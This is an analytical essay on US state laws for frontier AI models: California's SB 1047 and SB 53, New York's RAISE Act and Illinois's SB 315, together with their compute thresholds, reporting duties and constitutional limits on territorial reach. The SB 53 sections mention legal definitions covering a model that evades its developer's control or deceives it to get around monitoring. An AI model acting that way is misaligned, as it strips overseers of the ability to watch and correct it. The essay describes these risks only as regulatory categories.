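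The reply addresses only part of the home-market version. A rival that trained its model for less than $100 million would have had no duties, and a newcomer could have missed the deadlines that fell before training, as Larch did. Withdrawal, the other danger Lofgren raised, would have left Californians without access to some models. It would not by itself have shifted Californians to a rival with lighter duties, since every covered model offered in the state would have been subject to the same rules.

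The reply does little to address third markets. An American developer's duties under the bill would also have affected the model it sold in Jakarta, while on Wiener's reading a Chinese developer with customers there but none in California would have had no such duties.

Applying the bill to models offered in California doesn't answer the rival-state version of the objection, because foreign governments were outside the definition of a developer and an army that trains a model for its own use doesn't offer it to Californians. The better answer is that the bill was unlikely to slow American developers much. The protections required before training took some preparation, but the final text set no waiting period and required no state approval.

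### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He wrote that this could give the public a false sense of security, and that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether people used a system in high-risk settings, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He did not base the veto on companies leaving California or on competition with China.

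Newsom worried about curtailing innovation, but he disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's risks to national security. He wrote that a California-only law might well be justified if it rested on evidence. He then convened a group of experts, and Senator Scott Wiener put their recommendations into SB 53 the following year, according to *What They Are Saying*, published by Wiener's office.

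## SB 53 and the frontier laws of New York and Illinois

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch", and both descriptions are fair. Large developers must describe how they manage the worst risks and then do what they described. Every covered developer must report serious safety incidents to the state. SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models, and it does not require yearly audits or the ability to shut a model down.

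SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have since copied most of it. The three laws differ in how they connect a developer to the state, which is the main question for a company based in Hangzhou or Paris.

### Duties under SB 53

A frontier developer under SB 53 is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started training one and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) divides the main duties between them like this:

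| Duty | Trigger | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework; review it yearly; publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days | Qualifying as a large frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
| Publish a transparency report with basic facts about the model | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers |
| Add summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | Large frontier developers |
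| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Large frontier developers |
| Report a critical safety incident to the state | Discovering the incident (15 days) | All frontier developers |
| Alert a suitable authority, such as the police | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (24 hours) | All frontier developers |
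| Let safety staff report dangers and violations without retaliation, and tell them their rights | Employing such staff | All frontier developers |
| Provide an anonymous internal channel for those reports | Employing such staff | Large frontier developers |

The act also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

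SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury as a result, or if a catastrophic risk materializes. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft itself. SB 53 does cover one kind of incident in which nobody has been hurt. A developer must report that a model deceived it to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

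Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety framework, deciding which abilities it considers dangerous and what it will do about them. California can then penalise the developer for breaking its own rules. This makes the duty flexible, but a developer can limit its obligations by promising little.

Much of this work was already routine for the largest companies. The legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted and published such frameworks, though not all of them reported consistently enough. A small frontier developer's transparency report needs only a few items, including the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. The developer can use an existing model card, the document commonly published with a new model, if it contains them. So the size premise of the handicap objection looks weak for SB 53. The law sets no waiting period, and a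 developer can publish its report on the day of release.

### Internal use

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company reviews its safeguards before it uses a model extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight.

The regular summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services and cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that made no assessment in a quarter would seem to have nothing to send, although it would still have to do whatever it promised in its framework. The developer also sets the alternative schedule and only has to notify the office in writing.

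These duties go further than an ordinary market-access rule, because a company that uses a model only internally isn't offering it to anyone. SB 53 covers internal use because its duties depend on being a frontier developer, not on releasing a model. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical Canadian developer, has enough revenue to count as large. Its staff start using the new model in May, and its first Californian customers arrive in September. On the text alone, Larch owes California a summary of any risk assessment it makes over the summer. As under SB 1047, California would struggle to enforce that duty before September. After that, it would have a much better argument for asking about the internal use of Larch's next model.

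### Deployment to any third party

SB 53 defines "deploy" as letting a third party use, modify or copy a frontier model, or combine it with other software. The definition excludes sharing a model mainly so that somebody can develop or evaluate it. The third party can be anywhere, so one paying customer in Brazil would satisfy the definition. Neither the definition of a developer nor the duty to publish a transparency report mentions California.

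DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, compared SB 53 with New York's act and found no specific language in SB 53 about a developer's activity in California. A lawyer advising a foreign client therefore has the same problem as with SB 1047. The act must depend on some connection with California, but the text doesn't specify whether this should be an office, a training run or a customer.

Whether serving Californians is enough to bring a developer under SB 53 hardly matters to OpenAI or Anthropic, which have offices and many customers in California, but it matters a great deal to a foreign company whose only connection with the state is its users there. If it is enough, as Wiener argued about SB 1047, SB 53 works as a market-access rule. If a court held that the act covers only companies that develop their models in California, it would not apply to foreign developers or to an American developer that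 moved its development out of the state.

California's legislature had already used the wording that SB 53 lacks in an earlier law, AB 2013. That law requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data before a system "is made publicly available to Californians for use", whether or not Californians pay to use it, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The official summary at the head of SB 53 repeats the phrase about Californians when it describes existing law.

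AB 2013 is a straightforward market-access rule. If Californians can use the free chatbot offered by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, neither its price nor where it was trained exempts the company from the disclosure duty. Fine-tuning also counts as training, as the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* shows. However, Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* says that the law contains no penalty or enforcement procedure and that it is unclear which agency would enforce it. SB 53 has a penalty and an enforcer, but no equivalent phrase about availability to Californians.

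SB 53's definition of "deploy" also includes making a model available for copying and modification, so a company that trains a model and publishes its weights has to publish the transparency report. A hosting company in San Francisco that downloads the weights and sells access has no duties under the act, because it did not train the model. This makes clear who is responsible, but it puts all the responsibility on the company that may be hardest for a California court to reach.

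### Penalties and the revenue threshold

Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation and apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million is too small to fall in that category, so it must still publish transparency reports and report incidents but faces no civil penalty under the act if it doesn't. Safety staff at frontier developers of any size can sue over retaliation.

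The affiliate rule prevents a company from avoiding large-developer status by moving its laboratory into a small subsidiary. If Larch earns $100 million a year and a telephone company with revenue of $5 billion controls it, Larch is a large frontier developer. If other companies have the same controlling owner as Larch, their revenue also counts.

SB 53's penalties are much smaller than those in SB 1047, which could have reached $10 million or more for a first violation. The maximum for one violation of SB 53 is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the act's revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the companies that build most frontier models. The act gives the attorney general no express power to take a model off the market, so a foreign developer that ignored a penalty could perhaps keep serving Californians while the state tried to collect.

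### Alibaba, DeepSeek and the computing threshold

Leaving California doesn't take a company below the revenue or computing threshold. Microsoft and Amazon, both headquartered in Washington State, each take in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so only the computing threshold could exclude them. They would become frontier developers only by training a model above 10^26 operations themselves, not by selling access to another company's models through their cloud services.

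Alibaba also clears the revenue threshold easily. The Chinese group reported more than $130 billion in revenue for the financial year that ended in March 2025, and all of it counts, including revenue from its online shops.

It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek's revenue exceeds $500 million, because the company is private and publishes no full accounts. In early 2025 it reported a theoretical income of $562,027 a day, or about $205 million a year, assuming it charged the full price of its R1 model for all usage. It added that its real income was much lower. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer. If the two companies are under common control, the fund's revenue counts too, and it is unclear whether the total exceeds the threshold.

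For the models whose size both companies have described, revenue turns out not to matter, because the computing falls far short. A standard estimate of training computation multiplies three numbers: six, the number of parameters that work on each token (a word or piece of a word), and the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

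6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The estimate for V3 is about a thirtieth of the threshold of 10^26 operations. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, from May 2025, gives 22 billion active parameters for the largest model and about 36 trillion tokens, or 4.8 × 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the threshold. These estimates leave out reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts. But to reach the threshold, the later training would have had to use about twenty times as much computing as the first stage for Qwen3, and nearly thirty times as much for V3.

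These figures are self-reported and describe models from 2024 and 2025, so they can't show whether either company's 2026 models exceed the compute threshold. A model trained on 36 trillion tokens would need about 460 billion active parameters to exceed it. Outsiders can't check a model against the threshold unless the company publishes both its token and active parameter counts, or someone finds out how many chips the company used and for how long.

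If Chinese developers are still below the threshold, the second premise of the handicap objection holds in practice, even though SB 53 treats foreign and domestic companies alike. An American company that trains with as little computing as DeepSeek did is also exempt from the act. But people who make the objection worry about just this sort of competitor, one that builds nearly as good a model with a thirtieth of the computing. In SB 53's findings, the legislature accepted that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might become dangerous later, and left them to future legislation.

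By January 1, 2027, and every year afterwards, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether outsiders can verify that a developer or a model meets them, which is difficult when the threshold is based on training computation. The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to make any change.

### Compliance and enforcement since January 2026

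The state's side of the system started slowly. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers published in the act's early months, reports that the Office of Emergency Services had not released its official reporting system and was offering contact details in the meantime. In February, about a month after the law took effect, Wiener said it was too soon to judge it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

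No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been reported by late 2026. This is weak evidence of good compliance, because the attorney general may have opened investigations without announcing them and many violations would be hard for outsiders to detect.

It is also unclear whether any foreign developer has complied. Incident reports and summaries about internal use are exempt from California's public records law, so the public would not see such a filing by Alibaba. The office's first yearly report on incidents is due on January 1, 2027, but it will contain only anonymous, combined information. A safety framework would appear on the developer's website, but if a company hasn't published one, a reader can't tell whether it is breaking the law, believes it falls below a threshold, or thinks California has no authority over it. SB 53 doesn't require developers to register, so the state has no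 official list of the companies it expects to comply.

### New York's territorial link

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a rather different law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as close to SB 53, with a few important differences. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

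One difference is that New York's act has a scope clause. In the amended text, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, the act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Any one of these links is enough. A laboratory that trains a model in Albany has duties under the act even if it sells only to Brazilians, so in that respect New York has a development-based rule. A company that trains a model in Norway and offers it to New Yorkers also has duties, on the natural reading that it deploys the model partly in New York. If that company moved its offices but kept its New York customers, the act would still apply.

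The word "operating" may extend the act's reach further. If a New York company downloads an open-weight frontier model and runs it on its own machines, the model is operating in New York, even if the developer has never dealt with anyone there. The act doesn't define the word, but a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the law and could clarify the point.

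New York's act covers a model only if it is developed, deployed or operated in New York, whereas a duty under SB 53 covers a developer's frontier models generally. The difference matters for internal use. Suppose Larch already sells one model to New Yorkers and is testing its successor among its own staff in Canada. New York's act covers the older model but not the successor, so the state would have no right to a summary of the successor's risks until Larch brought it to New York or an employee in a New York office started using it. SB 53 has no such limit on its face.

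The amendment also removed a provision on "knowledge distillation", the use of a frontier model to train a smaller one, that could have mattered for Chinese developers. According to DLA Piper, the original law covered models made this way when the computing cost more than $5 million. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek put the rental cost of V3's training run at about $5.6 million, so the provision might have covered V3, even though it was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, if the accusation was right and New York could prove it.

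### Registration in New York and Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses nearly the same definitions as SB 53 and has no general scope clause. Only its registration duty is tied to activity in Illinois. A large frontier developer must have a current filing before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even partly.

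A court might conclude from this that the whole act concerns companies active in Illinois, or that the legislature stated a link to the state where it wanted one and deliberately omitted it elsewhere. The first reading seems more likely, because courts presume that a state's laws do not apply outside its borders.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial link in the text | None | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Only for registration, in similar words |
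| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting most critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration and fee | No | Yes, renewed at least every two years | Yes, renewed at least yearly |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, for large developers |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest civil penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

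New York and Illinois require large developers to register, which SB 53 does not. A developer must give each state its address, its business names and three contacts, and pay a share of the cost of running the state's registration system. A privately held developer must also name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. DeepSeek would have to disclose these owners if it met the thresholds. But neither state requires a foreign company to appoint a representative there, so DeepSeek's contacts could all be in China.

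Both states will publish lists of the developers that have filed, which should help with the uncertainty about foreign compliance in California. A bank in New York will be able to check whether its supplier has registered, and journalists can ask unlisted companies why they haven't. Officials also have less to prove when a filing is missing than in a dispute over the quality of a safety framework, though they would still have to show that the company had trained a model above the computing threshold.

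The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed. A large developer that stayed off the register for a year would owe $365,000 in penalties, which would do little to deter a company the size of Alibaba.

Both states place the duty to register on large frontier developers, but their penalty provisions refer to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a filing. Neither law defines "large frontier model". An official might therefore argue that a cloud company in Chicago owes the daily penalty for running an unregistered foreign model. That argument is probably wrong, because the penalty accrues for each day on which someone fails to file "as required", and the cloud company has no duty to file. To reach hosts of foreign open-weight models, legislators would have to write the laws more clearly.

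### Illinois's independent audits

New York's bill originally required outside auditors, but lawmakers removed the requirement before passing the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer, and must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

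The auditor examines the developer's internal controls and checks whether the developer has followed the law's transparency and framework duties. It doesn't certify that the model is safe. A developer with an undemanding framework could get a clean report, though the public would at least learn whether it had kept its promises.

Audits could make more difference for a foreign developer than for an American one. Illinois officials know little about what happens inside a laboratory in Hangzhou and can't easily send anyone to inspect it. SB 315 requires the developer to pay an auditor to do the inspection and sign the results. The developer may insist that the auditor read sensitive papers on its premises and take no copies.

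But equal audit rules may be harder for a Chinese company to follow. Illinois lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law, but not to comply with Chinese law. If Beijing forbade a company to disclose something the auditor needed, the company would have to break either Chinese or Illinois law or stop deploying the model in Illinois. A similar conflict could arise over the documents that California and New York make developers publish, since their lists of permitted redactions also leave out foreign law.

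### A national standard by copying

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard, because developers of advanced models will deploy them in those states and across the country. Levi and colleagues instead describe "an emerging patchwork". Both are partly right. The laws impose different deadlines and filings, but a company can generally satisfy all three by following the strictest version of each duty. A report within 72 hours of first reasonably suspecting an incident will normally also meet California's 15-day limit. A safety framework on a public website is available everywhere, so a company gains little by writing a separate one for each state.

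This resembles the spread of California's car standards, much of which came from other governments copying them. The AI laws needed no federal waiver and spread faster, and each state added provisions of its own. None of the three states accepts compliance with foreign rules as a substitute for its own requirements. OpenAI had asked California to accept a signature on the European Union's code of practice, but SB 53 lets the state accept only federal rules or guidance, and only in place of its own incident reporting. New York and Illinois likewise accept only federal substitutes. A French developer that already reports incidents in Europe would have to report them again to each state whose law applied.

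New York and Illinois also copied the threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer below it has no duties under any of the three acts, however many Americans use its models, so a foreign rival that trains its models with fewer operations would remain exempt even if more states adopted the same definition.

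## Proposition 12 and the constitutional limits on a US state

A US state that wants to regulate a model built in Norway or Hangzhou has to respect the dormant Commerce Clause, the limit on state laws that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), its most important recent decision on that limit, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of some pork because of how farmers had kept the pigs, even though nearly all of those farmers worked in other states.

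### From regulating farms to regulating sales

In 2008 California voters approved Proposition 2, which required the state's farmers to give laying hens, breeding pigs and veal calves enough room to turn around. Egg farmers could then object that the law handicapped them, because competitors in Iowa could keep hens in cheaper cages and still sell eggs to Californians. In 2010 the legislature extended the standard to all eggs sold in the state, wherever the farm was. A committee analysis described the aim as a level playing field for California's producers. Six other states sued and cited that aim as evidence of protectionism, but federal courts dismissed the case because those states lacked standing.

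Proposition 12, which about 63% of voters approved in November 2018, did the same for pork. It forbids businesses to sell whole pork in California if the meat comes from a breeding pig that was kept too confined to lie down, stand up, stretch its limbs or turn around freely, or from that pig's immediate offspring. Whether a pork chop can legally be sold in California can therefore depend on how a farmer in Iowa treated the pig's mother. The business that knowingly sells the meat in California breaks this rule, but the farmer doesn't break it by using a small stall.

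### The "almost per se" rule

Two farming groups challenged Proposition 12. In the Court's opinion, much of which Barnett and Blackman (2023) reprint in *Constitutional Law*, Justice Neil Gorsuch describes how much the groups conceded. They accepted that the law burdened Californian and out-of-state farmers alike, and so gave up any claim of discrimination, which is the core of what the dormant Commerce Clause forbids. They also accepted that a state may sometimes ban the sale of goods it considers immoral, such as those produced with child labour, wherever they are made.

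The groups asked instead for an "almost per se" rule, under which courts would strike down nearly any state law that had the practical effect of controlling commerce elsewhere. They relied on three older cases about prices. In the first, New York had barred milk from other states unless the farmer had received New York's minimum price. In the two later cases, New York and Connecticut had required alcohol sellers to promise that their prices in the state were no higher than in other states.

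Gorsuch answered that the Court had struck down those laws because the states were using them to take away out-of-state businesses' price advantages. A general rule against state laws that affect other states would threaten many ordinary ones, since product standards routinely change what distant producers do. All nine justices rejected the proposed rule. So a California AI law isn't invalid merely because a developer in another state has to change its training methods to comply.

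The Court did not decide how far a state may directly regulate conduct beyond its borders. Gorsuch noted that other parts of the Constitution, including its guarantee of due process, also limit a state's reach.

### The Pike test

The farming groups' second argument was that Proposition 12 failed the Pike test. Under this test, which comes from a 1970 case, a court can strike down a state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The groups estimated that complying with Proposition 12 would raise farm costs by 9.2%. Because California imports almost all its pork, firms in other states would bear most of that increase at first.

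The justices disagreed about whether judges should weigh such things at all, and about whether the groups had alleged a substantial burden:

| Justices | Should a court weigh these burdens and benefits? | Had the groups alleged a substantial burden? | Vote on the Pike claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss |
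| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Let it proceed |

Six justices thought courts should weigh burdens against benefits, and five thought the alleged burden was substantial, but only four held both views, so the groups lost five to four. Gorsuch objected that no legal rule allows anyone to compare a farmer's costs with a voter's moral views. Chief Justice John Roberts would have let the case continue, partly because he thought the law would affect farmers who did not want to sell to Californians.

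Lawyers writing about AI often rely on Gorsuch's explanation of why the burden was too small. He reasoned that farmers could give all their pigs more space, keep a separate herd for California, or stop selling there. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents this as the opinion of the Court, but only four justices joined that part. In a16z's panel discussion *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, the appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina points out that five justices disagreed with it. He adds that lower courts may have to follow it anyway, under a rule for finding the controlling opinion when the justices divide. A judge with an AI case could reasonably follow Gorsuch's reasoning or decline to.

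### Release in California and training elsewhere

AB 2013 is the California AI law closest to Proposition 12, because a developer breaks it by offering Californians a system without the required documents. SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models would have worked the same way if courts had limited it to releases in California.

Mezzina imagines a version of Proposition 12 that would have been harder to defend, in which California made it illegal to raise pigs inhumanely anywhere if the pork later reached the state. The law would have affected the same farms, but California would have been regulating what a farmer did in Iowa. SB 1047's duties before training went further because, as written, they applied even if the model never reached California.

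A legislature could avoid much of this problem by rewriting its law to work like Proposition 12, which makes the sale of pork depend on events before the pig was born. If California allowed a model's release there only when its developer had followed a safety protocol since before training, Larch, the hypothetical developer training in Norway, would break the law only by selling in California. A developer with no plans to sell there could still ignore the protocol.

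Redrafting doesn't help with a model that a company only uses internally, because there is no sale to regulate. Under SB 53, California can require OpenAI to send summaries of the risks of internal use, because OpenAI operates in California. A laboratory in Seattle or Hangzhou has a much better defence against the same duty. The constitutional limits could therefore create the imbalance behind the handicap objection, in which California's own developers are bound and outside ones are exempt.

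California could answer that an accident in a Seattle laboratory might harm Californians, for instance if a model attacked the power grid. Arnold & Porter thinks significant effects inside a state may be enough of a connection, though it says the courts have not settled this. But every state could make the same argument, and a risk to the whole country would give all fifty authority over every laboratory in it. The law scholar Kevin Frazier objects to this reasoning in *The Obstruction Doctrine* (2026), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute. He quotes the sponsor of New York's frontier bill, who wanted to protect "everyone in the city, state, country, and world".

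### The case against state AI laws

Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z, has an interest in these cases as an investor in AI companies. Two of its staff make its fullest argument. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, contend that Proposition 12 survived because pork producers had ways to limit their costs, and that AI developers often have none:

- Developers can't reliably leave a state, because somebody else may offer their model there, and nobody can keep an open-weight model out.
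- They can't confine compliance to one state, because a safety protocol describes the whole company.
- They can't pass on the cost to people who use a model free.

The argument that a developer cannot leave a state's market is strong for open-weight models but weak for most others. A company that runs its model on its own machines can block users who appear to be in New York and forbid business customers to serve New Yorkers. In a memo for the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group for AI start-ups, Arnold & Porter also singles out laws that apply whenever people use a tool in the state, even if its developer never offered it there. The word "operating" in New York's law could have that effect.

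When companies can't confine compliance to one state, that state's rules are more likely to spread across the country. This non-divisibility also makes the rules easier to attack under the Pike test, because the burden extends beyond the state. A California law requiring a chatbot warning is legally safer if developers can show the warning only to Californians, but a warning limited in that way doesn't help Texans.

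The argument based on free access is weaker. Perault and Ramaswamy concede that judges might treat free access as a business choice, which the Constitution doesn't protect. Several of the companies they name also sell paid subscriptions. They warn that New York's bill would bind every open-source developer and small companies would suffer most, but the computing threshold in the laws that New York, California and Illinois enacted excludes nearly all start-ups.

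The Pike test also requires a court to consider a law's benefits. Perault and Ramaswamy doubt that these laws have many, arguing that a malicious developer could follow every procedure and still release something harmful. That is a fair criticism of disclosure laws, but it would be hard to prove in court. Judges usually defer to a legislature's view of safety, and they would need unusually clear evidence to find that publishing a safety plan has almost no value.

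Arnold & Porter concludes that states are on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI that companies develop, deploy or sell within their borders. If a company can separate its markets, for example by blocking users based on their location, the firm thinks a Pike claim is unlikely to succeed. It sees more legal risk in a law that regulates development elsewhere merely because the company has employees or does some business in the state.

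The best general reply to the challengers is *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. In 1997 a federal court struck down a New York law on online adult material, reasoning that publishers could not tell which readers were in New York. Most large services can now tell where their users are. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring some pornography sites to check users' ages, and it acknowledged how much the internet had changed. The Texas case was about free speech, so it doesn't settle the Commerce Clause question. But it makes judges less likely to presume that an online company can't treat one state differently, so a challenger would have to prove the burden of doing so.

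The essay is too generous to state AI laws when it claims that they generally cover companies serving the state's residents and leave conduct wholly outside the state alone. AB 2013 fits that description, but the text of SB 53 has no such limit. William Jay, another lawyer on Andreessen Horowitz's panel, objects to laws that make a developer file papers with one state before it can deploy a model anywhere. SB 53's transparency report is open to that objection, because the act's definition of deployment would include a sale to a Brazilian customer.

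Frazier accepts that *Ross* weakened the dormant Commerce Clause, and proposes a different basis for striking down state laws, which he calls the obstruction doctrine. Under it, a state could not close off a national market, fragment a subject that needs one national rule, or impede a sustained federal initiative. He draws the doctrine from *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), in which Washington State refused to let Buck run a bus line from Seattle to Portland because it thought the route already had enough transport. The Supreme Court ruled for Buck. Justice Louis Brandeis reasoned that the state was deciding who could use its roads, to prevent competition, rather than how they could use them safely.

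*Buck* does little to help an opponent of SB 53, which regulates how developers behave and doesn't limit how many may compete. Registration in Illinois looks more like Washington's permit, but a developer registers by filing information and paying a fee, and doesn't have to show that the state needs another model. The idea that AI needs one national rule suits Frazier's purpose better, but Congress has so far declined to impose one by blocking state laws. Farlow recounts in *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”* that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to drop a moratorium on such laws. Frazier presents his doctrine as a proposal for others to develop, and courts would have to adopt it before it could protect anyone.

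Foreign developers may have one more argument. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust, because the law interfered with agreements the president had made with European governments. If Trump and Xi turned their "joint guardrails" into a formal agreement, a Chinese developer could argue that California's rules conflicted with it.

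### Personal jurisdiction over an online company

A valid law is of little use against a company that the state can't take to court. The Constitution's guarantee of due process limits a court's power over a particular defendant, which is called personal jurisdiction. A company can always be sued where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. Elsewhere, the case must arise from or relate to contacts that the company deliberately made with the state.

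*Briskin v. Shopify* (2025) made that easier to show for online companies. Brandon Briskin, a Californian, used his phone to buy sportswear from a Californian shop whose website used Shopify, a Canadian company, to process payments. He alleged that Shopify had installed tracking software on his phone without his consent and used the data to build a profile of him. Shopify replied that it treated customers the same way everywhere and had not singled out California. A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, accepted that defence.

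Eleven judges then reheard the case and ruled for Briskin by ten to one. They held that a company can aim its conduct at California without treating the state differently from others, provided it knowingly deals with people there. Otherwise a company that operated in every state could argue that it had targeted none of them. The court decided only that Briskin could sue in California, not whether Shopify had broken the law.

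A foreign developer whose chatbot has Californian account holders is in much the same position as Shopify, because it knows roughly where its users are and takes in their data. But the state's claim must also relate to those contacts with California. The connection would be clear if California sued DeepSeek for failing to publish a report on a model that Californians were using, but much weaker if only DeepSeek's staff had used the model.

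Open weights pose a harder jurisdictional problem. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no jurisdiction over an English manufacturer whose machine had injured a worker there. The manufacturer had sold the machine through an independent American distributor. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights and leaves the hosting to others could argue that it is in the same position. California could avoid this argument by following Proposition 12 more closely and placing a duty on the business that offers the model in the state, because its courts would have jurisdiction over a hosting company in San Francisco.

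*Briskin* does not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which belong to other circuits. Jurisdiction also does not guarantee payment, because courts in one country generally refuse to collect another government's penalties.

### California's presumption about its own statutes

California's courts presume that the legislature did not intend a state law to apply outside California, even where the Constitution would allow it, unless the law's wording, purpose, subject or history shows otherwise. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona sued Oracle, a software company then headquartered in California, over unpaid overtime. The California Supreme Court held that the state's overtime law covered the days they had worked in California. But they could not use the state's unfair competition law to claim overtime for work in other states, even though Oracle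 had decided in California that they were exempt from overtime.

The court in *Sullivan* looked at where the wrong happened, which was where the employee worked without proper pay. Under that approach, SB 53 probably requires a transparency report from Larch when it deploys a model to Californians, but not when it deploys one only to Brazilians. The safety framework is harder to place, because a company must publish one simply because it is a large frontier developer. A judge could find that a failure to publish happened at Larch's head office in Canada, or in California, where its customers would lack the information. The act's purpose of protecting the public favours California.

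Allon Kedem, also on Andreessen Horowitz's panel, thinks courts may read broad AI laws as covering only products deployed, used or sold in the state, partly to avoid constitutional problems. Under that reading, SB 53 would survive and work much like a market-access rule, but it would no longer cover models with no Californian users.

Andreessen Horowitz has drawn opposite conclusions from the lack of a territorial clause in California bills. In 2024 it argued that developers could escape SB 1047 by leaving California, because courts would confine the bill to the state. In 2025 Perault and Ramaswamy argued that AB 1018, which also lacked such a clause, could make a Washington developer liable even if it never did business in California. If a court applied the presumption, it would remove most of that risk to the Washington developer.

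Texas's AI act avoids the ambiguity. It covers companies that do business in Texas, make products or services that Texan consumers use, or develop or deploy AI there, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Such a clause overcomes a presumption about what legislators meant, but it can't expand a state's constitutional power. Doing business in Texas may not be enough to justify Texan rules for a company's laboratory in Norway.

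### The lawsuits of 2026

As of late November 2026, no court appears to have decided how *Ross* applies to a state AI law. The closest case was in Colorado, where a 2024 act required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026. It had no offices in Colorado and objected that the act covered development wholly outside the state (Cahill 2026, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). It also argued that the act could apply to a system anywhere if the system affected a single Coloradan (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*).

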